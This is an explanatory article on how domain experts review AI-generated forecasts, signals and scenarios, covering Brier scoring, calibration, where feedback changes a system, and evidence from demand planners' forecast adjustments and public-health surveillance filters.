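# Expert review of AI-generated forecasts, and how feedback changes what the models produce

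## What experts review and where their feedback goes

In expert review of AI-generated forecasts, people who know a field check, correct or rate what an AI system produces about the future. Most of these systems use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it, often combined with a search engine and other software. Governments, companies and research institutes use them to collect early signs of change, describe how events could unfold, and estimate the probability of future events. The reviewers usually know their subject, such as port logistics or epidemiology, better than they know AI. Their corrections may change only the document under review, or they may be fed back into the system and affect what it produces next.

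This work draws on two older traditions, forecasting and strategic foresight. Forecasters predict what will happen and how likely it is, while foresight practitioners explore several possible futures so that a plan holds up in more than one of them. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that the choice between them depends on the subject. When people understand the parts of a system and how they interact, they can reasonably try to predict one likely outcome. For climate change, geopolitics or changing lifestyles, she recommends considering the whole range of possible futures, including improbable ones.

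In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports that two-thirds of them already used AI in their foresight work. Of these users, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of change. Most kept to simple research tasks, and very few had built AI into the whole process. The benefit they named most often was saving time (39%).

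Their most frequent complaint (30%) was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output. Another 12% cited hidden sources and reasoning, and 10% cited bias from English-language, Western and historical data. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), an article on the same survey, warns that checking opaque output can turn foresight into an audit exercise. These are the opinions of only about 110 users, two-thirds of the 167 respondents, from three professional networks. Nobody compared their AI-assisted work with later events, so the percentages show which problems practitioners perceive, not how often the output is wrong. The tools have also changed a good deal since mid-2025.

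### Signals, scenarios and probabilities

Suppose a transport ministry wants early warning of port closures, and every night it runs an AI system over the trade press, weather services and union websites. The system's output comes in three kinds:

- A *signal* is a piece of evidence that may be an early sign of a larger change. Here it is a paragraph in a regional newspaper about harbour pilots who have broken off pay talks.
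- A *scenario* is a reasoned account of how events could unfold, which its makers offer as a possibility and not as the expected future. Here it is four pages on how, by 2050, higher storm surges and larger ships could leave the country dependent on a single deep-water port.
- A *probability forecast* puts a number on a defined event: 0.8 that the port will close to container ships for at least three consecutive days before 31 December.

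A reviewer can check whether the newspaper article behind the signal exists, whether the summary matches it, and whether the talks broke off this week or two years ago. It is harder to judge whether the signal matters. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes "weak" signals as those that leave it unclear what will change, or how much, and says that assessing their significance generally takes human judgement. According to the OECD's *Futures and foresight*, practitioners choose signals for their power to challenge an organisation's view of the world, not for how likely they are to "come true". A reviewer who deletes every signal that looks improbable may therefore remove the ones the ministry wanted.

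*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores early signals in hindsight, using 25 topics in AI and machine learning that had matured by 2024. The researchers searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for research directions that were rare at first and then grew, and kept those whose share of the literature in 2024 was at least a fifth above its earlier peak. Two of the researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed and kept 66 as signals. Seven AI systems then had to name the early signals of each topic from evidence published before 2024. The best system reached an F1 score of 10.1%. F1 combines the share of a system's suggestions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Many of the suggestions were plausible research directions that did not match any of the 66 signals.

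That test is strict because a system gets no credit for a real early sign that the frequency rule filtered out. Publication counts in one field are also little evidence about harbours. Still, the result should make reviewers wary of passing a signal because it sounds right.

Scenarios give reviewers less to look up. Reviewers can check the facts that a scenario starts from (the port's present depth, the published surge projections) and whether each step could lead to the next. The rest of the review consists of ratings. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, 45 workers from ten job roles rated AI-written risk scenarios on ten metrics. Two covered validity (plausibility and connection to the task), five covered utility (including usefulness and level of detail), and the other three were originality, rarity and novelty. These metrics are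 sensible, but a scenario could score well on all ten and never come close to happening.

Probability forecasts are the easiest to check, provided the question is precise. A question about a closure, for example, should specify whether a strike that shuts two of five terminals counts, who decides, and from which records. A reviewer can also test whether forecasts are consistent with each other before anyone knows the outcome. The probability of a closure before 31 December cannot be lower than that of a closure before 30 June. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the research, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that incoherent sets of forecasts tend to have larger errors. They treat coherence as a necessary condition at most, because a system can be consistent and wrong.

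### Scoring a probability

Once the date has passed and the outcome is known, forecasters say that the question has *resolved*, and they can score it. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. Write $p$ for the forecast probability and $o$ for the outcome, with $o = 1$ if the event happened and $o = 0$ if it did not. The score for one question is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. If the ministry's system gives 0.8 and the port closes, the score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. If the port stays open it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful mark of having contributed nothing.

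The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of a closure is $q$. The expected score of a forecast $p$ then works out as

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. With a true chance of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.20. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*: forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, neither hedging nor exaggerating.

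*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a calibrated system puts at 70% happen. It is a property of many forecasts together. As Xu and colleagues point out, about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% don't happen, so a single miss doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. A reviewer who marks the system down after each surprise will partly be responding to chance.

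Calibration is also not enough by itself. Suppose there are 100 forecasts, each for one port and one week, and ten closures. A system that answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but nobody at the ministry could use it. Another system gives 40% in 20 cases, eight of which are closures, and 2.5% in the other 80, two of which are closures. It is just as well calibrated, but the ministry can use it to decide which ports to watch and when, and its Brier score is lower, at 0.0675. Forecasters call this additional quality *sharpness*, and the Brier score rewards both sharpness and calibration.

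### Why a scenario for 2050 gets no score in time

The scenario can't be checked against the outcome until 2050. By then the ministry will have changed systems many times, so the result would come too late to correct the one that wrote the scenario.

Waiting until 2050 would not settle the matter, because a scenario contains dozens of claims without probabilities attached. Some will turn out true and others false, and there is no agreed way to combine them into a score. A scenario is also one of a set that its makers never expected to come true together. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* explicitly presents its 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 as hypothetical developments, not predictions. If the ministry reads about dependence on a single port and avoids the problem by deepening a second one, the scenario was useful even though it did not happen.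 Xu and colleagues exclude narratives without a scorable forecast from their survey.

The ministry can therefore score the system only on substitutes for the 2050 scenario. It can draw short-term questions from the scenario, such as whether the port authority will raise its flood-design level before the end of next year. It can also run the system on old evidence, as Zhou and colleagues did with research papers, or ask experts for ratings. A system could improve on any of these measures without getting better at describing 2050.

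### Four places where feedback can act

The reviewer might notice that 0.8 is too high because the system counted announced maintenance days as closures. That correction can take effect in four places.

1. **The published output.** The reviewer changes 0.8 to 0.5 and the ministry publishes 0.5. This is an *adjustment*. The system itself is exactly as it was, and it will probably make the same mistake about the next port.
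2. **The conversation.** The reviewer types that maintenance days do not count. The comment becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next answer, and that answer may improve. The effect normally ends with the conversation.
3. **The set-up around the model.** An engineer adds the definition to the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), removes the maintenance calendar from the sources, or writes a rule that filters such days out. Every later run starts from the new set-up, whoever is using it.
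4. **The model's weights.** Weights are the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, that determine what output follows from a given input. In training, developers take a large collection of corrections, ratings or outcomes and alter the weights so that output of the preferred kind becomes more probable.

Only training changes the model itself, though a reviewer who sees a good answer after commenting may think the model has learned. Some systems also store notes between sessions. Xu and colleagues describe one, ForecastCompass, which keeps a memory of predictive factors and another of calibration lessons, and updates both when questions resolve. Its forecasts can change from month to month while the model's weights stay fixed. A separate correction step, which developers fit to data, can also move the model's probabilities towards the observed frequencies without changing the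 model.

Where a correction is applied affects how many answers it changes and how easily someone can undo it. An engineer can delete a bad line from a prompt in a minute. Training a model on bad corrections can change its answers to questions no reviewer looked at, and the usual fix is to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

In foresight work, most expert corrections are probably never used to train the model. In the survey by the OECD and the World Economic Forum, 51% of respondents used off-the-shelf tools, 12% used customised ones and 32% used a mixture. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can edit its forecasts, comment on them and rewrite prompts, but the company that owns the model decides whether to train on any of that feedback. The company can also replace the model on its own schedule, so a ministry's forecasts may change even when its reviewers have given no feedback.

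### Approval, outcomes and drift

*Approval feedback* records whether a person liked or accepted an output, such as a thumbs-up, a plausibility rating, or an editor's decision to keep a paragraph. *Outcome feedback* records what happened. Approval feedback takes seconds to give and can cover every signal and scenario the system produces, while outcome feedback arrives late and exists only for questions precise enough to resolve.

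Reader approval and accuracy can favour different forecasts. Suppose the system drafts two forecasts of whether the pilots' dispute will close the port. One gives a probability of 0.8 and a vivid account of the breakdown in talks. The other gives 0.3 and notes that most such disputes in the past ended without a closure. Readers prefer the vivid one, and the port stays open. Approval feedback then favours the draft with a Brier score of 0.64 over the one with 0.09, although lower scores are better. A single outcome could also mislead, but luck tends to average out over several hundred questions, while a shared taste for vivid writing does not. Xu and colleagues warn that fluent explanations can mask poor calibration, and that nobody should take a long rationale as a sign of a good forecast.

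Expert reviewers often give reasons as well as a verdict. A reviewer might write that a port has no container terminal, which others can check. If the organisation stores only "accepted" or "rejected", that reason is lost and the system receives only the verdict as feedback. Outcomes are also imperfect feedback, because a published forecast can influence the event it predicts. For example, a minister who reads a probability of 0.8 in a forecast about stalled talks may send a mediator, and the talks may resume.

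A *review loop* is a repeated cycle in which feedback affects later output. An edit that changes only the published page does not create one. A loop is meant to change the output, so change alone doesn't indicate a problem. *Drift* is sustained movement away from the stated objective over repeated cycles, measured against a fixed standard.

Suppose the ministry's stated objective is to miss as few closures as possible. Its reviewers delete signals they find far-fetched, an engineer turns the deletions into selection rules, and within six months the weekly list shrinks from 60 signals to 15. The reviewers are pleased with the shorter list, but they can't tell whether the system has drifted from the objective, because they never see the signals the new rules leave out. The ministry can check with a fixed test set, for instance 40 past closures and the documents available a month before each.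 If the system flagged 36 of the closures at the start and still flags 36, the rules have removed noise. If the count falls to 31 and then to 24 over successive rounds of rule changes, the system has drifted.

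## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

A demand planner estimates how much of each product a company's customers will buy in the coming weeks or months, so that the company can decide how much to make, order and store. Software produces the first estimate, and the planner can change it. Sales figures soon show whether the original or the adjusted estimate was closer, so demand planning has a long measured record of experts correcting machine forecasts. Most of those machine forecasts came from fairly simple statistical programs.

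The working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the routine at three manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) and a retailer. At the start of each month, or each week at the retailer, software forecast demand for every product from its past sales. A typical method was exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent sales count for more. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met, reviewed promotional plans, weather forecasts and stock levels, and agreed on a final figure. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the pharmaceutical company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

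These changes were adjustments in the strict sense. The software worked from past sales alone, so nothing the planners decided affected its next forecast.

### Measuring what a planner adds

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 cases of shampoo. The planner knows a promotion is coming and raises the figure to 120. Sales turn out to be 108. The planner was right that sales would exceed the software's forecast, but the adjustment increased the error from 8 cases to 12.

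Write $S$ for the software's forecast, $F$ for the final forecast and $A$ for actual sales. The value added by the planner is

$$|S - A| - |F - A|,$$

which here is $8 - 12 = -4$. A change in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the change needed. The shampoo forecast needed to go up by 8, so any increase below 16 would have helped, and 20 was too much.

One month is weak evidence about a planner, so companies repeat the comparison. If the software forecasts 100 again the next month, the planner cuts this to 80, and sales are 70, the error falls from 30 to 10, a gain of 20. In the third month, the planner raises the forecast from 100 to 105 and sales are 99, a loss of 5. Over the three months, the planner's changes reduce the error by an average of about 3.7 cases, although two of the three made the forecast worse. Practitioners call this average *forecast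 value added*. To compare products that sell in different quantities, they usually divide each error by actual sales and average the percentages.

### Results at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. On average, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the companies but not at the fourth, a retailer. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

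The planners changed 61% to 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers and 8% to 14% at the retailer. For the forecasts they changed, the table gives the working paper's mean error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasts changed | Number | Error before the change | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% (20.2%) | 39.6% (17.6%) |
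| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% (20.7%) | 26.6% (15.7%) |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% (21.2%) | 64.9% (43.2%) |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% (25.0%) | 28.5% (20.9%) |

At the manufacturers, upward changes raised the mean error by 10.5 percentage points, while downward changes lowered it by 20.3. Across all 7,405 changes, the error fell by an average of 3.6 points, as Fildes and Goodwin report. If the planners had made only the downward changes, the average reduction across the same forecasts would have been about 9 points.

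The manufacturers' upward changes made the typical forecast slightly better, which lowered the median error, but a minority of very bad forecasts raised the mean. The percentages also exaggerate the difference between upward and downward changes. A forecast of 300 when sales are 100 is wrong by 200%, but a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%.

That problem doesn't affect a count of how often planners moved a forecast the wrong way. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward changes were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism, a tendency to expect too much from good news such as a promotion. Among the manufacturers' downward changes, 47% went the right way but not far enough, and only 25% went too far. That also fits optimism, though caution would produce the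 same pattern.

Fildes and Goodwin found another explanation for the retailer's very poor results. Its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 for this reason, and then score badly because of the deliberate margin. But the planners called the result a forecast, so colleagues could mistake it for the most likely level of sales. The planners had also never decided what risk of running out of stock was acceptable.

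A business may care more about other results than about forecast accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a bakery study in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### Half the products, and little sign of learning

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applies the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustment typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward changes were the most useful. A count of products leaves out the size of the effect, so planners could still improve accuracy on average if they helped a lot on one half and did slight harm on the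 other. More worryingly, the researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the software lacked, and planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

Fildes and Goodwin (2024) note in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, that a large error in the previous forecast is one reason planners adjust the next one. Planners can react to an error without learning from it. If the software overestimated shampoo sales last month because a delivery failed, a planner who responds by cutting this month's forecast will probably make it less accurate.

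The best evidence on learning comes from the four companies. After a manufacturer's planners had moved a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of the changes in the following period were also in the wrong direction, close to the 32% for all changes. For upward changes the figure was 43%, compared with 34% of all upward changes. These figures also make it unlikely that planners were right about an effect but expected it a month too early. They do not prove that no planner learned, because products that are hard to predict will appear more often among the forecasts that follow a mistake.

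Fildes and colleagues also checked whether past errors predicted later ones, which shouldn't happen if planners had already taken the past errors into account. When planners at the retailer raised the forecast, each case of error in one week was associated with a further 0.57 cases of error in the next, other things being equal. The deliberate stock margin may explain part of this, and planners sometimes had only provisional sales figures when they made the forecast.

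The planners also had little to learn from, because their screens did not show past sales and errors clearly and they had no reliable summary of whether their changes had helped. Better displays might not have been enough, however. The working paper cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making unnecessary adjustments while a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

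### Why planners change the number

Planners often have information that the software lacks. At the four companies, it was mostly about promotions, price changes, the weather and stock. The researchers could not observe how good the information was, so they used the size of the change to the forecast as a proxy, assuming that planners make big changes only when they trust their information. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. The retailer's smaller upward changes did worse than chance, with 36% in the right direction.

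Planners make other changes in response to random movement in the sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin sat in on review meetings and found that people explained every swing, including with explanations that contradicted each other from one year to the next. Planners were so attached to recent data that they sometimes gave the software only the last six months, which made its forecasts worse and gave them more reason to intervene. Distrust of the software was sometimes justified. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate on average than either the software or the planners.

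Planners also face pressure from colleagues. Sales and marketing staff are enthusiastic about their own promotions, and they attend the meeting where the forecast is agreed. The working paper cites an earlier study of product managers at one multinational, in which 92% thought that office politics influenced their forecasts.

Fildes and Goodwin also point to the illusion of control. Adjusting a forecast takes skill and effort, and people who put effort into something tend to believe they have more influence over it than they do. They thought planners made some very small changes to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that planners in meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early on than of those discussed later, when everyone is tired. This is an anecdote, but a company could easily check it against its own records.

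### Which remedies work

The most common advice is to make planners record a reason for every change. Fildes and colleagues suggest a standard list of reasons, which might discourage baseless changes and would let the company check later which kinds of reason hold up, but they did not test this. Three of the four companies had software with a notes field, but planners used it so haphazardly that they could not use it to explain their own past changes. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons.

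The researchers also tested several other remedies on later data they had held back. One was to cancel the smaller half of the planners' changes. Another was to use the midpoint between the software's figure and the planner's, which for the first month of shampoo sales gives 110, an error of 2. A third was to use a statistical model to estimate from past results how much weight the planners' changes deserved. The table shows the mean error under each.

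| Forecasts changed | Software alone | Planner's figure | Smallest half cancelled | Midpoint | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

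Cancelling small changes saves planners time, but it did not improve accuracy, because it left the large upward mistakes in place and removed many small downward changes that had been right. Using the midpoint between the computer's forecast and the planner's improved accuracy for upward changes. It reduced accuracy for downward changes, because planners were already cutting too little and the midpoint made their cuts even smaller.

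The statistical correction did best overall. For the manufacturers' upward changes, though, it only reduced the mean error to about that of the software alone (the median was two points lower). In the more recent analysis of 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues also found that removing bias from the adjusted figures improved them. *A planner centric approach*, an opinion piece by van Hove (2024), reports research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine-learning method that corrects planners' judgements beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, for the most part, in the field.

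Automatic correction might stop working once planners know about it. They may put less effort into their judgements, as the 2006 working paper warns, or exaggerate their changes to offset the correction. A planner who expects the system to halve every increase can ask for twice as much, and the correction would then be helping to change the habits it was fitted to.

A company could also forbid all changes, but people may then refuse to rely on the software. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their participants could choose between the algorithm and their own forecasts, which a company planner often can't. If the finding holds in companies, it may be sensible to allow small changes rather than ban them, and to ask planners for evidence before a large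 increase, though none of the company studies tested that rule.

### A randomised experiment

In the four-company study, the planners chose which forecasts to change. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a field experiment, *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), that instead randomly assigned how much people could intervene. The researchers worked with a multinational consumer goods maker that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. A neural network and a standard statistical time-series method predicted weekly demand for 1,888 products in a six-step process.

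The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks and capped the number of products in the most laborious one. Nobody intervened in the forecasts for 873 products. For another 746, forecasters could intervene at two steps, reviewing how demand divided between regions and how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail and did not know about the experimental conditions.

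The table shows average errors as a share of actual demand, so 0.50 means an average error equal to half of actual demand. The study measured two-week and thirteen-week errors differently, so figures can be compared only within a row. New products are those launched less than six months earlier.

| Products and horizon | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
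| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Intervention at every step more than doubled the error for new products. For established products, it halved the thirteen-week error, but limited intervention did best at two weeks. Revilla and colleagues think experienced forecasters know how established products usually sell and notice when something unusual is happening. They think people see patterns in noise when a new product has little history. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

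The results cover only the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so they can't show whether that week was typical or whether the forecasters improved during the year. The worst figures also depend on few products. About a quarter of the products were new, so the group with full intervention probably contained around 70 new ones. Thirteen weeks counts as a long horizon here, so the experiment is a poor guide to scenarios for 2050.

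### What carries over to language models

None of these studies tested a language model. Their method of measuring value added should also work for probability forecasts, with the Brier score in place of the sales error. When the transport ministry's reviewer lowers the probability of a port closure from 0.8 to 0.5, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.25 if the port stays open and worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 if it closes. On average, the change helps if the true chance of a closure is below 0.65, halfway between the two forecasts. The ministry can also sort its reviewers' changes by size and direction, as Fildes and colleagues did, to see whether one kind causes most of the loss in accuracy.

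The percentages from demand planning probably don't carry over to language models. The software at the four companies used only past sales data, so planners could improve its forecasts with facts that anyone at the company knew. A language model with a search engine may already have factored in news of the promotion or the strike, and a reviewer who adjusts for it would count it twice. In that case, the reviewer's advantage would come from unpublished information, such as an internal plan or a phone call with the harbour master.

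A language model also gives reasons for its forecast, which could make a reviewer too reluctant to change it. Research on forecasters who consult such models could test this. The model may also revise its forecast when the reviewer objects, so the ministry has to save the first answer before anyone comments on it. Even with good records, the ministry would learn more slowly than the companies did. The food manufacturer's planners alone changed more than 2,000 forecasts in under two years, while a ministry might see a few dozen questions resolve in that time, too few to tell whether a reviewer's changes helped because of skill or luck.

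## Analysts who screen signals collected by machines

Demand planners could eventually compare every forecast with sales, including the forecasts they had not changed. Analysts who screen the news for early signs of trouble rarely have such a complete record. Software collects the articles and discards many of them, and the analysts judge what is left. If the software discards the first report of an epidemic, the analysts may never find out that it did.

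Analysts at public-health agencies have screened signals collected by machines since the 1990s. In *event-based surveillance*, the agencies search news reports, rumours and other informal sources for events that could endanger health, because official figures can arrive late. Laboratories and health ministries later confirm many of the outbreaks, so researchers can check the signals against what happened.

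### From news article to alert

Canada has run the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) since 1997. In *Global Public Health Surveillance using Media Reports*, Carter, Stojanovic and colleagues (2020) explain the software they helped rebuild. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes how the staff used it.

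About 7,000 articles arrived each day in 2021. Most (84%) came from Factiva, a commercial news service, through search queries that the analysts wrote and kept refining. Software grouped near-copies of the same agency story, so that one report printed in 200 newspapers did not look like 200 outbreaks. It separately tracked small but important differences, such as a new death toll.

The software then translated foreign articles into English. Carter and colleagues admit that the translations are noisy. One Chinese character can mean "horse", the surname Ma or "twenty-first", which matters when tracking a disease of horses. The analysts could check the original because together they read all nine of the system's languages.

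Next, a classifier scored each article for relevance. It was a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups. It was trained on about 1,400 documents to distinguish first-hand reports of health events from opinion pieces, retrospectives and stories about "Bieber fever". Software published the high-scoring articles straight to a database for subscribers and discarded the low-scoring ones. Only the articles in between went to an analyst.

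That still left roughly 3,500 articles a day, of which 1,000 to 1,500 ended up in the database. GPHIN had the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff, who covered 18 hours on a weekday. Spread evenly over those hours, the articles came in at more than three a minute for whoever was on shift, and they also had to write a daily report. As a shortcut, the software listed 20 to 50 statistically unusual combinations of a health term and a place, few enough for an analyst to read properly.

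An analyst who found something worrying discussed it with colleagues on shift and the senior epidemiologist. They considered the source's credibility, the number of people affected, and criteria adapted from the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting health emergencies. If a director approved, GPHIN sent an Alert, an email with a link to the article, to 982 people. By then, the analysts had only partly verified the story. World Health Organization (WHO) guidance defines an alert as an event already verified and assessed for risk, so the panel thought "signal" a more accurate name. If the story proved false, Canadian officials could read about it in a later daily report, but international subscribers, who were more than half of the recipients, got no correction by email.

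### What the filter hides

Suppose the transport ministry's system collects 1,000 items in a week and 50 of them matter. The filter passes 100 items to an analyst, and 40 of those matter.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the analyst | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Rejected by the filter | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of passed items that matter, here 40%. *Sensitivity* is the share of important items that the filter passes, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The analyst can work out precision from her own verdicts, but not sensitivity, because it depends on 10 important items she never sees. If an engineer tightens the filter so that it passes only 50 items, 30 of which matter, the analyst will see precision rise to 60%, but she won't see that the filter now misses 20 important items instead of 10.

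After COVID-19 appeared, GPHIN's analysts searched the previous months' data for signs they had missed and concluded that they had no information that would have produced an earlier signal. This is good practice, but such a search can reveal a filter's mistakes only if it includes the articles the filter discarded. The Public Health Agency of Canada's panel found that earlier attempts to evaluate the agency's surveillance systems had relied mainly on self-assessment.

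### Scores against real outbreaks

The first reports of COVID-19 show how fast these systems can be. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the WHO, picked up an article about pneumonia in Wuhan at 03:14 UTC on 31 December 2019, according to the European Commission. GPHIN's analyst on duty noticed the outbreak 16 minutes later, at 10:30 p.m. Ottawa time. These times show how quickly the system and the analyst noticed a published story, but they don't include the weeks in which a disease can spread before a journalist hears of it.

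Longer comparisons show weaker results. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) checked EIOS and HealthMap, an automated system from Boston Children's Hospital, against records of seasonal influenza in 24 countries. The systems detected only 22 of 238 outbreaks (9.2%) within two weeks of onset. They did much better with no time limit, and EIOS detected every outbreak in nine countries. But in 15 countries, more than half of the outbreak was typically over by the time EIOS detected it. Its precision ranged from 0% in Costa Rica to 100% in Iran. Seasonal influenza is a hard test because it comes back every year and its first cases are hardly newsworthy. The systems would probably detect an unfamiliar disease sooner.

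*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (2013), by Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, examined signals about H5N1 bird flu from March 2010, in a project that included GPHIN. Individual systems had a sensitivity of 38% to 72% and a precision of only 3% to 24%. Pooling their signals raised the sensitivity to 93%. The figures are old, but pooling should also help newer systems, as long as they draw on different sources and so miss different events.

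More recent evaluations mostly measure workload and speed. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to screen 99,945 articles between June and October 2023 and found 425 events, about one for every 235 articles. The agency detected eight of these events before the WHO officially listed them, by an average of 20 days. Some of that lead reflects the time the WHO takes to verify an event before listing it. In the Americas, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemic Intelligence*, staff screen over two million pieces of information a year. In 2024 they found 1,418 potential signals, which led to 150 recorded events, 92 of them substantiated.

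An agency can miss fewer events by reading more, but the added work can be large. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (2026) describes how the team that watches for foreign health threats at Germany's Robert Koch Institute evaluated its use of EIOS in July 2023. Over two weeks the team reported 20 signals, 16 from EIOS and four from elsewhere. Adding more EIOS sources improved sensitivity and speed slightly but raised the number of articles to screen from 1,138 to 35,546. The four signals from elsewhere show that a second channel can reveal some of the events a system misses, though not those that both channels miss.

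The best count of wrongly rejected items comes from a system in which people, not software, collected the reports. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* covers the 2018 to 2020 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, during which investigators rejected 163,409 alerts about possible cases. The researchers compared the alerts with the official definition of a suspected case and found that 2,764 of the rejected ones met it. These made up only 1.7% of the rejections, but because so many alerts were rejected, they were 15% of all the alerts that met the definition. Many of the 2,764 people may not have had Ebola, since the definition covers suspected cases rather than confirmed ones.

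### Language models in the same role

Some monitoring systems now use language models. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, a review of the field, describes custom models in EPIWATCH, a system developed at the University of New South Wales. The *EIOS Newsletter* (2025) announced a browser extension from the WHO's African office that uses an AI text classifier to highlight probable alerts for analysts. The newsletter says the extension improves speed and accuracy but gives no figures. Highlighting is safer than deleting because the other articles stay on the screen, although an analyst with thousands to read may soon stop opening the ones that aren't highlighted.

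A limited search found no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that counted how many confirmed outbreaks a language model caught and missed when used as a filter. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* came closest. It had models estimate, among other things, how likely each social media post about conjunctivitis was to indicate an outbreak, and how large and severe the outbreak was. Many of the posts were artificial, with characteristics the researchers had set in advance. The study tests whether a model reads a post correctly, but not whether an agency relying on the model would hear about an outbreak in time.

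A language model would plausibly do better than GPHIN's older classifier, which was trained to judge relevance only from 1,400 examples. The language model can follow an instruction such as "keep reports of unexplained illness", even if a report uses none of the usual words. That expectation still needs testing. A fair test would give both filters the same archived articles, including those the old filter discarded, and would use outbreaks that happened after the language model's training data ends.

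### Ranking without a right answer

Government horizon scanning uses a similar division of labour. *Horizon Scanning* (Bengston, Mauno and Hujala, 2024), a research note from the US Forest Service and the University of Eastern Finland, describes most automated scanning as semi-automated, with software finding possible signals and analysts examining and prioritising them. The team first decides what it wants to know, then collects signals in a database, groups and ranks them by criteria such as credibility, likelihood and impact, and reports to planners and policymakers. The note recommends searching fringe sources, because change often begins far from mainstream thinking. A filter trained on articles that analysts found relevant in the past could easily remove that material.

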